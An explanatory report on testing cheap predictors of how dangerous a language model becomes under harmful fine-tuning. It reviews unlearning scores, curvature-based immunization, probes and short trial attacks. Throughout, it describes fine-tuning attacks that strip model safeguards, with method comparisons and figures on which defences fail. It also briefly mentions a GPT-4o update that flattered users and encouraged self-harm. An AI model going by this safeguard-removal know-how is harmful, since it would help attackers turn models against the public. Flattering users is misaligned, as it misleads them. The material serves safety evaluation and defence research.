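# Testing cheap predictors of dangerous fine-tuning against real fine-tuning attacks

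## What is being predicted, and why the prediction must be tested

A cheap predictor of dangerous fine-tuning is a score that estimates how dangerous a language model could become if someone trained it further. A developer would compute it from the current model before release, using a small fraction of the resources needed to carry out the harmful training and examine the result. Researchers have proposed several such scores. To find out whether a score can be trusted, someone has to run real fine-tuning attacks on a set of models and compare the results with the score's predictions.

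### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model's output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces the kind of text its developer wants. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the finished model further on a new, usually small, dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, and an attacker might use the same procedure to train the same model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

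Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. Low-rank fine-tuning, best known as LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For example, a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning learns two thin tables, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. This means training only about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the total, which takes much less memory. An attacker loses very little effectiveness by using the low-rank method. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open models and graded their answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully compliant, specific and convincing). Full fine-tuning reached 0.82 on average and low-rank fine-tuning 0.81.

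Training methods also differ in what the trainer supplies. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer provides requests with model answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Token Buncher* (2025) compared the two methods for harmful purposes. Supervised training in large steps removed a model's refusals but badly damaged its general ability, while small steps preserved more of that ability but made the attack weaker. Reinforcement training made a stronger attack and did less damage to general ability.

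Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights can be downloaded and retrained. Companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload data and the company trains the model on its own machines without giving them the weights. Some models can be fine-tuned both ways. The weights of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, are free to download, and the company also sells fine-tuning of it through a service named Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A company that runs a service can screen the data and close accounts, but it can't control how people fine-tune a downloaded copy.

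*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four groups who might download a model: ordinary users who modify nothing, skilled developers with a single machine and public tools, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Ordinary users can still end up running a modified model, because a professional team can strip its safeguards and upload the result. Because these groups differ in skill and resources, any estimate of danger has to specify an attacker budget, meaning the data, compute and expertise the attacker is assumed to have.

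### Two things an attacker may want

Suppose someone asks a model to find a way into a company's payment system. If the model could do it but declines because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, fine-tuning that makes it comply is called refusal removal. If the model tries but fails because it is bad at finding security holes, fine-tuning that makes it succeed produces a capability gain, which is an increase in what the model can do in a dangerous field, regardless of whether it would comply with a request.

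Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with little data and little money. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes research in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned model also answered kinds of harmful request that were absent from the ten examples, so the training probably uncovered abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) attacked one open-weight model and three models on the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All four refused almost every harmful request before the attack and very few after it, when each scored above 80% for harmfulness.

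Given results like these, a predictor of refusal removal is of little use, because a developer can simply assume that an attacker will get past an open-weight model's refusals. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, including five with special defences, reached at least 0.74 on their scale under the worst attack, with general ability mostly intact. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that the effort required varies from model to model and is not always clear.

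Capability gain is harder to predict. It depends on what the model has already partly learned and on the quality of the attacker's training data, and models differ in how much they can improve with further training.

### Why tests of the released model mislead

Developers have long judged safety by putting harmful requests to the finished model and counting refusals. This measures only the unmodified model, which a serious attacker has no reason to use. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. On one set of biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version scored above human experts. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract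 from it through fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues want the same for every fine-tunable model, open or closed.

The error matters more because developers cannot correct it after releasing a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, then restored the previous version when outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

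Even so, developers rarely run fine-tuning attacks on their models before release. Casper and colleagues found none in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of a harmful fine-tuning test carried out before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) has since listed a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities among the tests of Inkling. Other developers do part of this testing. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy of testing models intended for open release without the protective filters of its own web service. The document had disappeared from the company's site a day later, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Testing without the filters comes closer to what people download, but it does not measure what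 the model can do after they fine-tune it.

### What a full attack costs

The direct remedy is a full fine-tuning attack, which is an actual attempt, at a stated budget, to train the model toward dangerous use. Removing refusals this way may cost very little, but increasing capability costs far more. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary able to spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time alone. Specialists in the field must also carefully select examples that teach a frontier skill, and some of the datasets took more expertise to build than a novice would have. Engineers then have to run the training, fix what breaks and check that a higher test score reflects a real skill. For one model, this plausibly means weeks of work.

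A developer usually has to attack more than one model. To know how much danger a release adds, it must compare the release with models already in circulation, and a fair comparison requires attacking those too, which OpenAI lacked the capacity to do. Tse and colleagues also recommend fresh tests of the affected parts whenever the training data, the training method, the architecture or the model's use of tools changes materially. A developer with several candidate versions a month cannot run a seven-figure attack on each.

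A score that takes minutes could therefore save a lot of computing time, judging by results on a related problem, attacks that use cleverly worded prompts and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that running a suite of six such attacks took 1,731 seconds on a high-end chip for each harmful request. The fastest substitute, which gives the model the plain request and records whether it complies, took about one second. For the paper's 300 requests, that is roughly 144 hours per model for the attacks and five minutes for the substitute.

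### The four parts of a validation study

A low price is no use if the score is wrong, and a study that checks it has four parts:

1. a set of models, varied enough that some turn out more dangerous than others;
2. a score for each model, which the researchers compute before any attack, so that no attack result can influence it;
3. the result of a full fine-tuning attack on each model, which serves as the ground truth, the standard against which they check the predictor;
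4. a comparison of the scores with the results.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, carried out all four on a small scale. They studied unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model, and attacked it with relearning, which means recovering that knowledge by fine-tuning. They made 30 models, one for each combination of five unlearning methods, three amounts of knowledge to remove and two model sizes. They scored each model by how much the removal was concentrated on the weights that mattered most for the unwanted knowledge. Then they attacked every model and measured how much knowledge came back. They compared the models' order by score with their order by recovery using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A good score should give a correlation close to −1 here, since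 a high score predicts little recovery. Their score gave −0.78, while an older score that measures only how far the weights have moved in total gave −0.36.

Two precautions make this result more credible. One of the five unlearning methods was the authors' own and used the same idea as the score, so they repeated the comparison without it and still got −0.74. They also left out models that unlearning had badly damaged, because such models can look resistant to attack when they are only broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows this problem. It tested a different score on 11 versions of one model and found a rank correlation of 0.65 with the knowledge recovered. The versions with badly damaged general behaviour recovered little under attack.

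Still, both studies used small models, and relearning restores skills a model once had. A predictor used to decide whether to release a model has to predict whether fine-tuning could give that model skills it may never have had.

### Six invented models

A predictor's scores can also correlate well with the results of real attacks and still rate a dangerous model as safe to release. In the made-up example below, six models each receive a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how well the model would do on a test of dangerous skills after a full attack. The developer has decided that 60 or more is too dangerous to release.

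| Model | Score before any attack | Result of the full attack | Release on the score alone? | Dangerous after the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | yes | no |
| B | 18 | 20 | yes | no |
| C | 27 | 25 | yes | no |
| D | 35 | 38 | yes | no |
| E | 48 | 50 | yes | no |
| F | 41 | 81 | yes | **yes** |

The score puts A to E in the right order and comes within three points of the true value for each. It misplaces only F, by one rank, so it orders 14 of the 15 possible pairs of models correctly. The rank correlation is 0.94, the same figure Beyer and colleagues report for their one-second substitute across six families of models. This would look like a success in a paper, but a developer who trusted the score would release all six models, including F, the one an attacker would pick.

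F is a missed danger, meaning a model that the predictor calls safe but that an attack makes dangerous. The opposite error is a false alarm, a model that the predictor calls dangerous but that no attack within the budget makes dangerous. A false alarm keeps a useful model from the public or leads the developer to run an unnecessary full attack. A missed danger is worse, and nobody can undo it after an open release.

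Perhaps F's training data contained a lot of relevant science that the model rarely brings up unprompted, so a little fine-tuning has a large effect, while A to E have no such knowledge to draw out. A score could then work on those five models and still miss F. Dangerous models are rare, which makes such scores hard to validate, and a study with only one model like F provides little evidence about how often the score would miss others.

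### The worst case stays out of sight

The table's "Result of the full attack" column records what one team achieved against each model, which may be less than the most that any attacker with the stated budget could achieve. A developer wants to know that maximum, but nobody ever observes it. If W is this true worst case and A is the result of the test attack, then A = W − s, where s is the attack shortfall. The shortfall is zero if the test attack was the best possible at that budget and positive otherwise, but its size is unknown.

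A successful attack proves that a model can be made dangerous, but a failed one shows only that this attempt failed. Strictly, then, simulated attacks and ordinary tests both give lower bounds on the worst case, and the attack's bound is usually higher. Tse and colleagues instead write that simulated attacks give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary tests do.

Published defences suggest that the shortfall is often large. Researchers who design protections against fine-tuning often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other people attack, the best protections last around several hundred training steps. Testing every attack is impossible because the attacker can vary the data, the training algorithm, the size and number of steps and more, and the combinations soon exceed any computing budget. Results from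 different teams are also hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models that never saw certain hazardous texts in training, lists earlier attacks and finds that they differ in models, data and nearly every setting. Its own models withstood more fine-tuning than any earlier work had tried, but this doesn't show whether they would withstand any more. Wallace and colleagues, who had OpenAI's resources, concede that they too may have fallen short of the maximum.

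A weak attack in a validation study can make the predictor look more accurate than it is. If the team in the invented example had used a poor method and reached only 43 with model F, the score of 41 would have looked excellent, and the study would have reported six good predictions out of six. A stronger attack can later make the predictor look worse. If another team used better training data a year later and reached 70 with model D, the score of 35 would go from a near hit to a second missed danger, though neither the model nor the score had changed.

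## How cheap predictors work

A cheap predictor is a function that takes a model M and a small data sample D and returns one number, the score s = φ(M, D). The sample determines which danger the score is about. It might be a few hundred passages on computer intrusion, or a set of questions with known answers. Some predictors also take an earlier version of the model, because they score the difference between the two versions' weights.

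Most published predictors leave the model's weights unchanged. They run the model on the sample or inspect the weights, which takes seconds or minutes. A short trial attack instead fine-tunes a copy of the model for a small part of the attacker's budget, and the developer uses the early result to predict the final one. This takes more compute, but it measures the process that worries the developer, while the other predictors depend on a theory of what makes that process fast or slow.

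### Distance between the old weights and the new

The simplest score, which comes from research on unlearning, is the straight-line distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning. This is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Computing it takes one pass through the two weight files and doesn't require running the model. The score applies only to edited models, because a newly trained model has no earlier version to compare with.

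Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the unlearning methods that best resisted relearning in small image classifiers were those that had moved the weights furthest from the original. They trained networks on 50,000 pictures, made them unlearn a set of unusual ones, and then fine-tuned them on only the remaining pictures. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a network trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50%. The knowledge had therefore survived unlearning in a dormant form.

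The intuition is that a brief fine-tuning run in small steps changes the weights only slightly. It can therefore return an unlearned model to the original weights, which contain the knowledge, if the model is close to them, but may not if it is far away. Siddiqui and colleagues also used linear mode connectivity, which mixes the weights of the two models in changing proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and records the error of each mixture. If the error rises in the middle, a barrier separates the two models, and returning to the original through fine-tuning should be harder.

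Neither measure did well on language models. Chen and colleagues computed the barrier for 42 models made by four unlearning methods and got zero every time, so the barrier could not rank the models. The problem with distance is that every change to the weights adds to it, even one that removes no knowledge.

Adding random noise to a large share of the weights in a 14-billion-parameter model moved it a distance of 404 from the original, close to the 443 for the paper's own unlearning method. But the noisy model had forgotten almost nothing. It answered 56.2% of a set of computer-security questions correctly, against 58.3% for the original. After a relearning attack, its accuracy fell another 2.7 points, because there was almost no lost knowledge to recover. Judged by distance, or by the change under attack, the noisy model looked about as resistant as the properly unlearned one.

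A short distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, followed a smooth path between two unlearned versions of a language model. Along that path, test scores for forgotten and retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of how much the models leaked about their training data varied across its range from −100 to +100.

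### Which weights moved

If distance fails because it doesn't measure where a change falls, a score that does should work better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on text about the knowledge to remove and recorded its activations, the signals that pass between its layers. They then split the activations into directions, ordered by how much the activations varied along each one. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning made most of its changes along these directions, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

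Their approximate formula for the share reversed after T steps of attack is 1 − exp(−cvT), where v is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues used this to design a defence but did not turn it into a predictor. The defence gave mixed results. Adding it to the best existing combination of methods cut accuracy on computer-security questions after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%, but adding it to a common method on its own cut accuracy only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

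Chen and colleagues did build a predictor on the place of the change. They call it the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG, and it has five steps:

1. Run the original model on 128 passages about the knowledge to remove (the forget sample) and 128 passages about knowledge to keep (the retain sample). Each column j of a weight table multiplies one incoming signal. Record the average strength of that signal on the forget sample, f_j, and on the retain sample, r_j.
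2. Give every weight w_ij a forget importance, F_ij = |w_ij| × f_j / r_j, and a retain importance, R_ij = |w_ij| × r_j / f_j. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.
3. Square the change that unlearning made to each weight: D_ij = (new w_ij − old w_ij)².
4. Compare the pattern of changes with each pattern of importance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. This gives A_f = cos(F, D) and A_r = cos(R, D), computed over all the scored weights together.
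5. Subtract one from the other: FRAG = A_f − A_r.

A made-up model has two weights, both of size 1. The signal into the first weight has strength 4 on the forget sample and 1 on the retain sample, and the signal into the second has strength 1 on the forget sample and 4 on the retain sample. The forget importances are then 4 and 0.25, and the retain importances are 0.25 and 4. An edit that changes only the first weight, by 0.5, gives A_f = 0.998 and A_r = 0.062, so FRAG is about 0.94. An edit that changes both weights by 0.5 gives 0.75 for each, so FRAG is 0. The second edit moves the model further (0.71 against 0.5), so a score based on distance would give it the safer rating.

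The same subtraction lowers the score of random noise. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the noise had a higher A_f (about 38%) than the paper's unlearning method (22%), so it would have scored higher without the subtraction. With the subtraction, the method scored 9.20 hundredths and the noise 0.39 hundredths. The correction is incomplete, because RMU, a common unlearning method that had removed some of the knowledge, scored only 0.19 hundredths, below the noise.

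FRAG should predict relearning because of how fine-tuning changes weights. At each step, the change to a weight depends on its gradient, the rate at which the training error changes with that weight. For a weight in column j, the gradient has the incoming signal x_j as a factor. If x_j is close to zero on the attacker's data, the gradient is too, and the weight barely moves from the value unlearning gave it. An edit to weights whose incoming signals are large only on the forgotten topic should therefore survive fine-tuning on other topics.

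That protection weakens once the attacker has data on the forgotten topic, because this data reactivates the signals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, so the attack in their main test trained on both kinds of data. It used AdamW, a common training algorithm that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. With AdamW, a small but steady gradient can still move a weight a long way, so an edit is protected only if the signal is almost absent.

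Computing FRAG took 25 seconds for a model with one billion parameters and about four minutes for one with 14 billion. The shortest relearning attack in the paper took about 30 minutes on the smaller model and over an hour on the larger.

The test on 30 models used language models of one and three billion parameters that had unlearned invented author biographies. The researchers measured recovery by how much of an answer they had to supply before the model could complete the rest word for word, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model needs no help. The rank correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the six models made with the researchers' own unlearning method, it was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

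The paper also lists each model's scores and attack results, but the reported FRAG correlations of −0.78 and −0.74 can't be reproduced from that list. Recalculating from it gives exactly the reported correlations for distance, −0.36 and −0.10, but for FRAG it gives about −0.6 for all 30 models and about −0.3 without the authors' own method. The listed scores are rounded, which creates ties, but no way of breaking the ties produces the reported FRAG figures. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so another team could find the source of the difference. Until then, the lower figures are safer to rely on. They still show a stronger correlation for FRAG than for distance, but by a much smaller margin.

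Most of the remaining correlation comes from the difference between pruned and dense models. Two of the five unlearning methods prune the model, setting a selection of weights to zero. The other three are dense methods, which change almost every weight a little. All the pruned models scored at least 0.22 (in hundredths) and all the dense ones 0.016 or less, and the pruned models usually recovered less knowledge. Among the 18 dense models alone, the listed scores have almost no correlation with recovery, about 0.1. For example, two of the one-billion-parameter models scored −0.002 and 0.003, yet one recovered 0.08 under attack and the other 0.64. Chen and colleagues themselves say that FRAG separates dense from selective changes far better than it ranks dense methods. A developer already knows whether it pruned its model, so it needs a score least for that comparison.

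The choice of formula may also have made the result look stronger than it is. The researchers tried five ways of measuring a weight's importance on the 15 smaller models. The correlations they report range from +0.57, which has the wrong sign, to −0.92 for the version they kept. The version that did best on these models may do worse on new ones.

### How steep and how flat the loss is

Another family of scores estimates how quickly harmful fine-tuning would lower the loss, which measures how badly the model reproduces the answers in the training data. One can picture a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill in steps. In a round bowl, the steepest way down leads straight to the bottom. In a long, narrow valley with steep sides and an almost level floor, the steps must be short to avoid bouncing from side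 to side, so progress along the floor is very slow.

The condition number, κ, measures how narrow the valley is. It is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest, so it is 1 for a round bowl and large for a narrow valley. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai et al., 2025) starts from a standard result for plain gradient descent, which trains a model by stepping downhill in proportion to the slope. For a bowl-shaped loss, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times its starting value. After 100 steps, this limit is less than 0.003% of the starting value if κ is 10, but about 90% if κ is 1,000.

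The researchers use this to define an immunized model, one that is hard to fine-tune for harm and easy to fine-tune for other purposes. Their attacker keeps the main part of the model fixed and trains one new layer on top of it. They call the model immunized if it meets three conditions:

- the condition number for the harmful task is far higher than it would be if the attacker trained the same layer directly on the raw data;
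- the condition number for the harmless task is no higher than it would be on raw data;
- the model still does its original job about as well.

In this simple setting, a developer could compute the score without running an attack or collecting harmful answers, because the curvature depends only on the fixed part of the model and the harmful inputs.

The same mathematics shows that immunization is impossible if the harmful and harmless data vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, because no change to the model can then raise one condition number and lower the other. That would be a serious obstacle in a field where dangerous and ordinary research look much alike. The proofs cover only linear models, though Zheng and colleagues found that their method also worked on two kinds of deep image network.

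*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high condition number is not enough to immunize a model. The result above gives an upper limit on the distance that remains, and training can do much better than that limit. Suppose a loss has two weights, with a curvature of 1,000 along one and 1 along the other, and each starts at a distance of 1 from its best value. The condition number is 1,000, and the loss starts at 500.5. One step of gradient descent, with the right step size, removes the whole error in the steep direction. The second weight hardly moves, but the loss falls by 99.9%, to about 0.5. An attacker for whom that loss is low enough can stop there.

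Nguyen and colleagues therefore also require the gradients of the harmful loss to be small near the released weights, so that each step of the attack reduces the loss only slightly. They prove a lower bound on the remaining loss, and this bound stays high only if the condition number is large and the gradients are small along the attacker's path. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and gradient descent on the full dataset at every step, while real attacks use small batches and usually other algorithms.

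They tested the two ingredients, separately and together, as defences for a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack trained the model on 1,000 examples, one fifth of them harmful. After ordinary safety training alone, 23.9% of the attacked model's answers to malicious requests were harmful. Raising the condition number cut this to 20.1%, flattening the plateau cut it to 10.4%, and doing both cut it to 3.7%. This suggests that a predictor based only on the condition number would miss much of what slows an attack. The comparison is rough because nobody can compute the exact condition number of a model this size. The full curvature table would need a row and a column for every weight, so they used the largest and smallest gradients from small groups of examples as stand-ins.

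Curvature estimates that take little compute can also be noisy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* approximates the curvature along each weight by nudging all the weights at random and measuring how the gradients change. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the estimated curvature shifted by 22% to 27% after an unlearning method that left the text predictions unchanged. A much more effective method produced shifts of 52% on the targeted topic and 27% on unrelated text. The estimation error is therefore probably about a quarter of the original value, so a score based on this estimate could not distinguish small real changes from none.

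The score with the rank correlation of 0.65, from the same study, uses gradients instead of curvature. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient over a sample of text, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It then measures how far unlearning shifted these sensitivities, as a percentage of their original size. Computing the shift on unrelated text as well helps detect broken models. Under the study's rule, unlearning counts as globally destructive if the shift on unrelated text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the shift in the targeted field. A developer could use this rule to exclude broken models from a comparison.

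### Reading out what the model already knows

Distance and curvature concern the path that an attack would take. Another approach is to look for dangerous knowledge that the model already has but doesn't normally output, since fine-tuning may only have to make the model output it. The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the model on examples with known answers, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the answer, without changing the model. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the layer contains the relevant information.

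*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compares probing with fine-tuning on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences. To limit misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. The researchers tested whether the model could still predict how mutations affect these viruses by measuring the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory results.

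The usual prediction is the probability the model assigns to the mutated sequence. The original model scored 0.034 on this measure, close to zero, and an earlier evaluation had taken such a low score as evidence that the model contained little information about these viruses. Fine-tuning on viral sequences for 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours on a high-end chip, raised the score to 0.164. A linear probe on the original model, fitted on 5,600 mutations and tested on about 148,500 others, reached 0.159 without fine-tuning.

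The two results are almost identical, but they come from different test sets. The fine-tuning result, 0.164, covers all 16 laboratory datasets, while the probe result, 0.159, covers only what remained of 14 datasets after researchers removed examples for the probe. The predictions also differ in kind, because the probe learned from laboratory results and the fine-tuning used only sequences. Testing a single model also can't establish whether probes predict attack results in general. For that, researchers would have to probe and attack many models, then check whether those with the best probe results became the most dangerous.

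As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's result was 52.8% higher, which puts Llama's at about 0.10. Most of Evo 2's score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from the laboratory examples, and only the rest Evo 2's biological knowledge. Without such a control, a developer could easily mistake an ordinary probe score for a sign of danger.

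Still, the experiment showed that a low-compute reading could miss a danger. Two such readings of the same unmodified model disagreed, and the reassuring one was wrong about what the model contained. The practical risk remains limited because all these correlations are low. Wei and colleagues say that the model is not easy to exploit for malicious purposes.

Perplexity takes even less compute, since it needs only a single run of the model over the sample. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text or sequence. A model that gives equal probability to each of the four letters of the genetic code has a perplexity of 4, and one that always predicts the right letter with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Low perplexity on dangerous material suggests that the model has learned that material well.

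In the same study, perplexity was a reasonable guide to the model's predictions of mutation effects but a poor guide to its predictions of virulence, meaning how severe an infection a virus causes. Fine-tuning on viral sequences lowers the model's perplexity on them, and its probability-based predictions of mutation effects improved steadily during this training. Virulence was predicted with a separate probe, which reached a correlation of 0.46 at the original model's best layer. Fine-tuning on sequences from the relevant viruses then lowered perplexity sharply within 100 steps but raised the best correlation by only 5%. A developer who estimated the gain in virulence prediction from the fall in perplexity would have greatly overestimated it. Relying on perplexity could also lead a developer to underestimate the original model's ability to predict virulence, because the model already held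 information about virulence when its perplexity on those viruses was high.

### Short trial attacks

In a trial attack, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for a short time and measures how much more dangerous it has become. This requires no theory about which weights matter or how curved the loss is, and it can take little compute. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on one group of viruses and tested it on a closely related virus that was missing from the training data. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of computing, the model's perplexity on that virus had fallen to the level of familiar, harmless sequences. For more distant relatives, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps had no significant effect in another. How dangerous the model appears after a trial attack can therefore depend on which sequences the developer tests.

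The early result can also rank models in the wrong order. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different defence against harmful fine-tuning (their own BECON, and the older TAR and RepNoise). They measured the share of harmful answers after more and more passes through the attack data.

| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
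|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

After five passes, BECON looks almost perfect and TAR has largely failed. After 20, RepNoise is ahead, and after 100 the three are practically equal. A five-pass trial measures how fast each defence fails, but an attacker who runs 100 passes ends up with much the same model whichever defence was used. Scores based on curvature also estimate speed, so they have the same limitation.

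Chen and colleagues compared RMU, another dense method called NPO, and their own pruning method after one, two, three, five and ten passes, and the order did hold throughout. The scores changed greatly, however. On the scale from 0 to 1, the pruned model's score rose from 0.12 after one pass to 0.75 after ten. A one-pass trial would have correctly identified the most resistant method but given a false impression of how well it resists more passes.

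The step size also matters. At half the usual step size, the RMU model regained almost nothing, reaching 0.05, and looked like the safest of the three. At the usual step size, the same single pass through the data took it to 0.46, by far the worst result.

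## What counts as a successful attack

To check any of these scores against real attacks, researchers need a number that describes how each attack turned out. They have used at least four:

- compliance, meaning how fully the attacked model answers harmful requests;
- the attacked model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge;
- whether the attacked model crosses a danger threshold fixed beforehand;
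- the number of training steps a model withstands before its safeguards fail.

Tests of compliance and tests of knowledge can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. After an attack that uses little compute, a very small model may answer every question about pathogens but get most of the answers wrong, so it would look dangerous only on the compliance test. A predictor that works for one outcome may be useless for another, so researchers have to choose the outcome before they can test the predictor's accuracy.

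### Compliance, with a limit on lost ability

Compliance is easy to measure. Researchers give the attacked model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a second language model, the judge, grades the answers. Hossain and colleagues get their 0-to-1 scores from a judging method called StrongREJECT.

Heavy training can raise the harmfulness score while ruining the model. Before any attack, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B answered 59% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. When Hossain and colleagues chose the full fine-tuning run by harmfulness score alone, accuracy had dropped to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. This run was the most successful if judged only by compliance, but such a model could give an attacker little practical help.

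They therefore count an attack as successful only if compliance rises and general ability mostly survives. For each pair of model and attack they ran a sweep of 40 runs with different training settings. They discarded every run that cut MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% of its starting value, and took the most harmful of the rest. If H(r) is the harmfulness after run r, U(r) the general ability after it and U₀ the ability of the released model, the attack result is

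A = the largest H(r) among runs with U(r) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

For Qwen3-8B, this excludes any run that ends below about 53%.

Of the nine attacks in TamperBench, five train the model on harmful examples in English, one trains it on harmful examples in French, and two train it on harmless text to test whether safeguards also fail by accident. The ninth manipulates the model's internal signals without changing its weights. Sweeping its settings would have taken too much compute, so it ran with one fixed setting.

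MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general ability, though not for every skill. When an attack lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. Scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to MMLU-Pro scores, so a study of biological danger should measure ability in biology directly.

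Multiple-choice tests also miss some of the damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 models of several sizes and found that their multiple-choice accuracy almost didn't change. But when the models answered harmless trivia questions in their own words, a judge typically rated the answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than before fine-tuning.

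The 10% limit is a convention, and some results depend on it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked a defended version of the model Zephyr-7B. The model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of 13%. The attack is therefore a clear success under a 20% limit but doesn't count under a 10% limit. Hossain and colleagues repeated their analysis with a 20% limit and found that harmfulness rose sharply for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Reporting results under two or three limits requires no new runs.

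The choice of U₀ also matters, because a defence may have damaged the model before release. A version of Llama-3-8B protected by the defence TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. An attack that leaves it at 17% stays within the limit, even though it is then about as weak as the wrecked Qwen3-8B. Using the undefended model's score as U₀ would avoid this problem.

### Refusal removal leaves little to predict

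The earlier figure of at least 0.74 for all 21 models already includes this limit. Among them, the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90 under their worst attack. A developer who guessed 0.88 for each of these would be off by at most 0.02. No predictor can improve much on that, and a rank correlation over such close results would mostly reflect measurement noise.

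Changing the judge can change a score more than changing the model does. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the undefended 7–8B models scored between 0.82 and 0.85. When Hossain and colleagues regraded the answers with a smaller judge trained to reproduce StrongREJECT's scores, Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 0.85 to 0.76. The Llama and Qwen models of that size ranged from 0.69 to 0.76 with this judge, so the original scores were close together partly because of the grading. This is a problem for anyone trying to predict the differences between models, because those differences depend on the judge.

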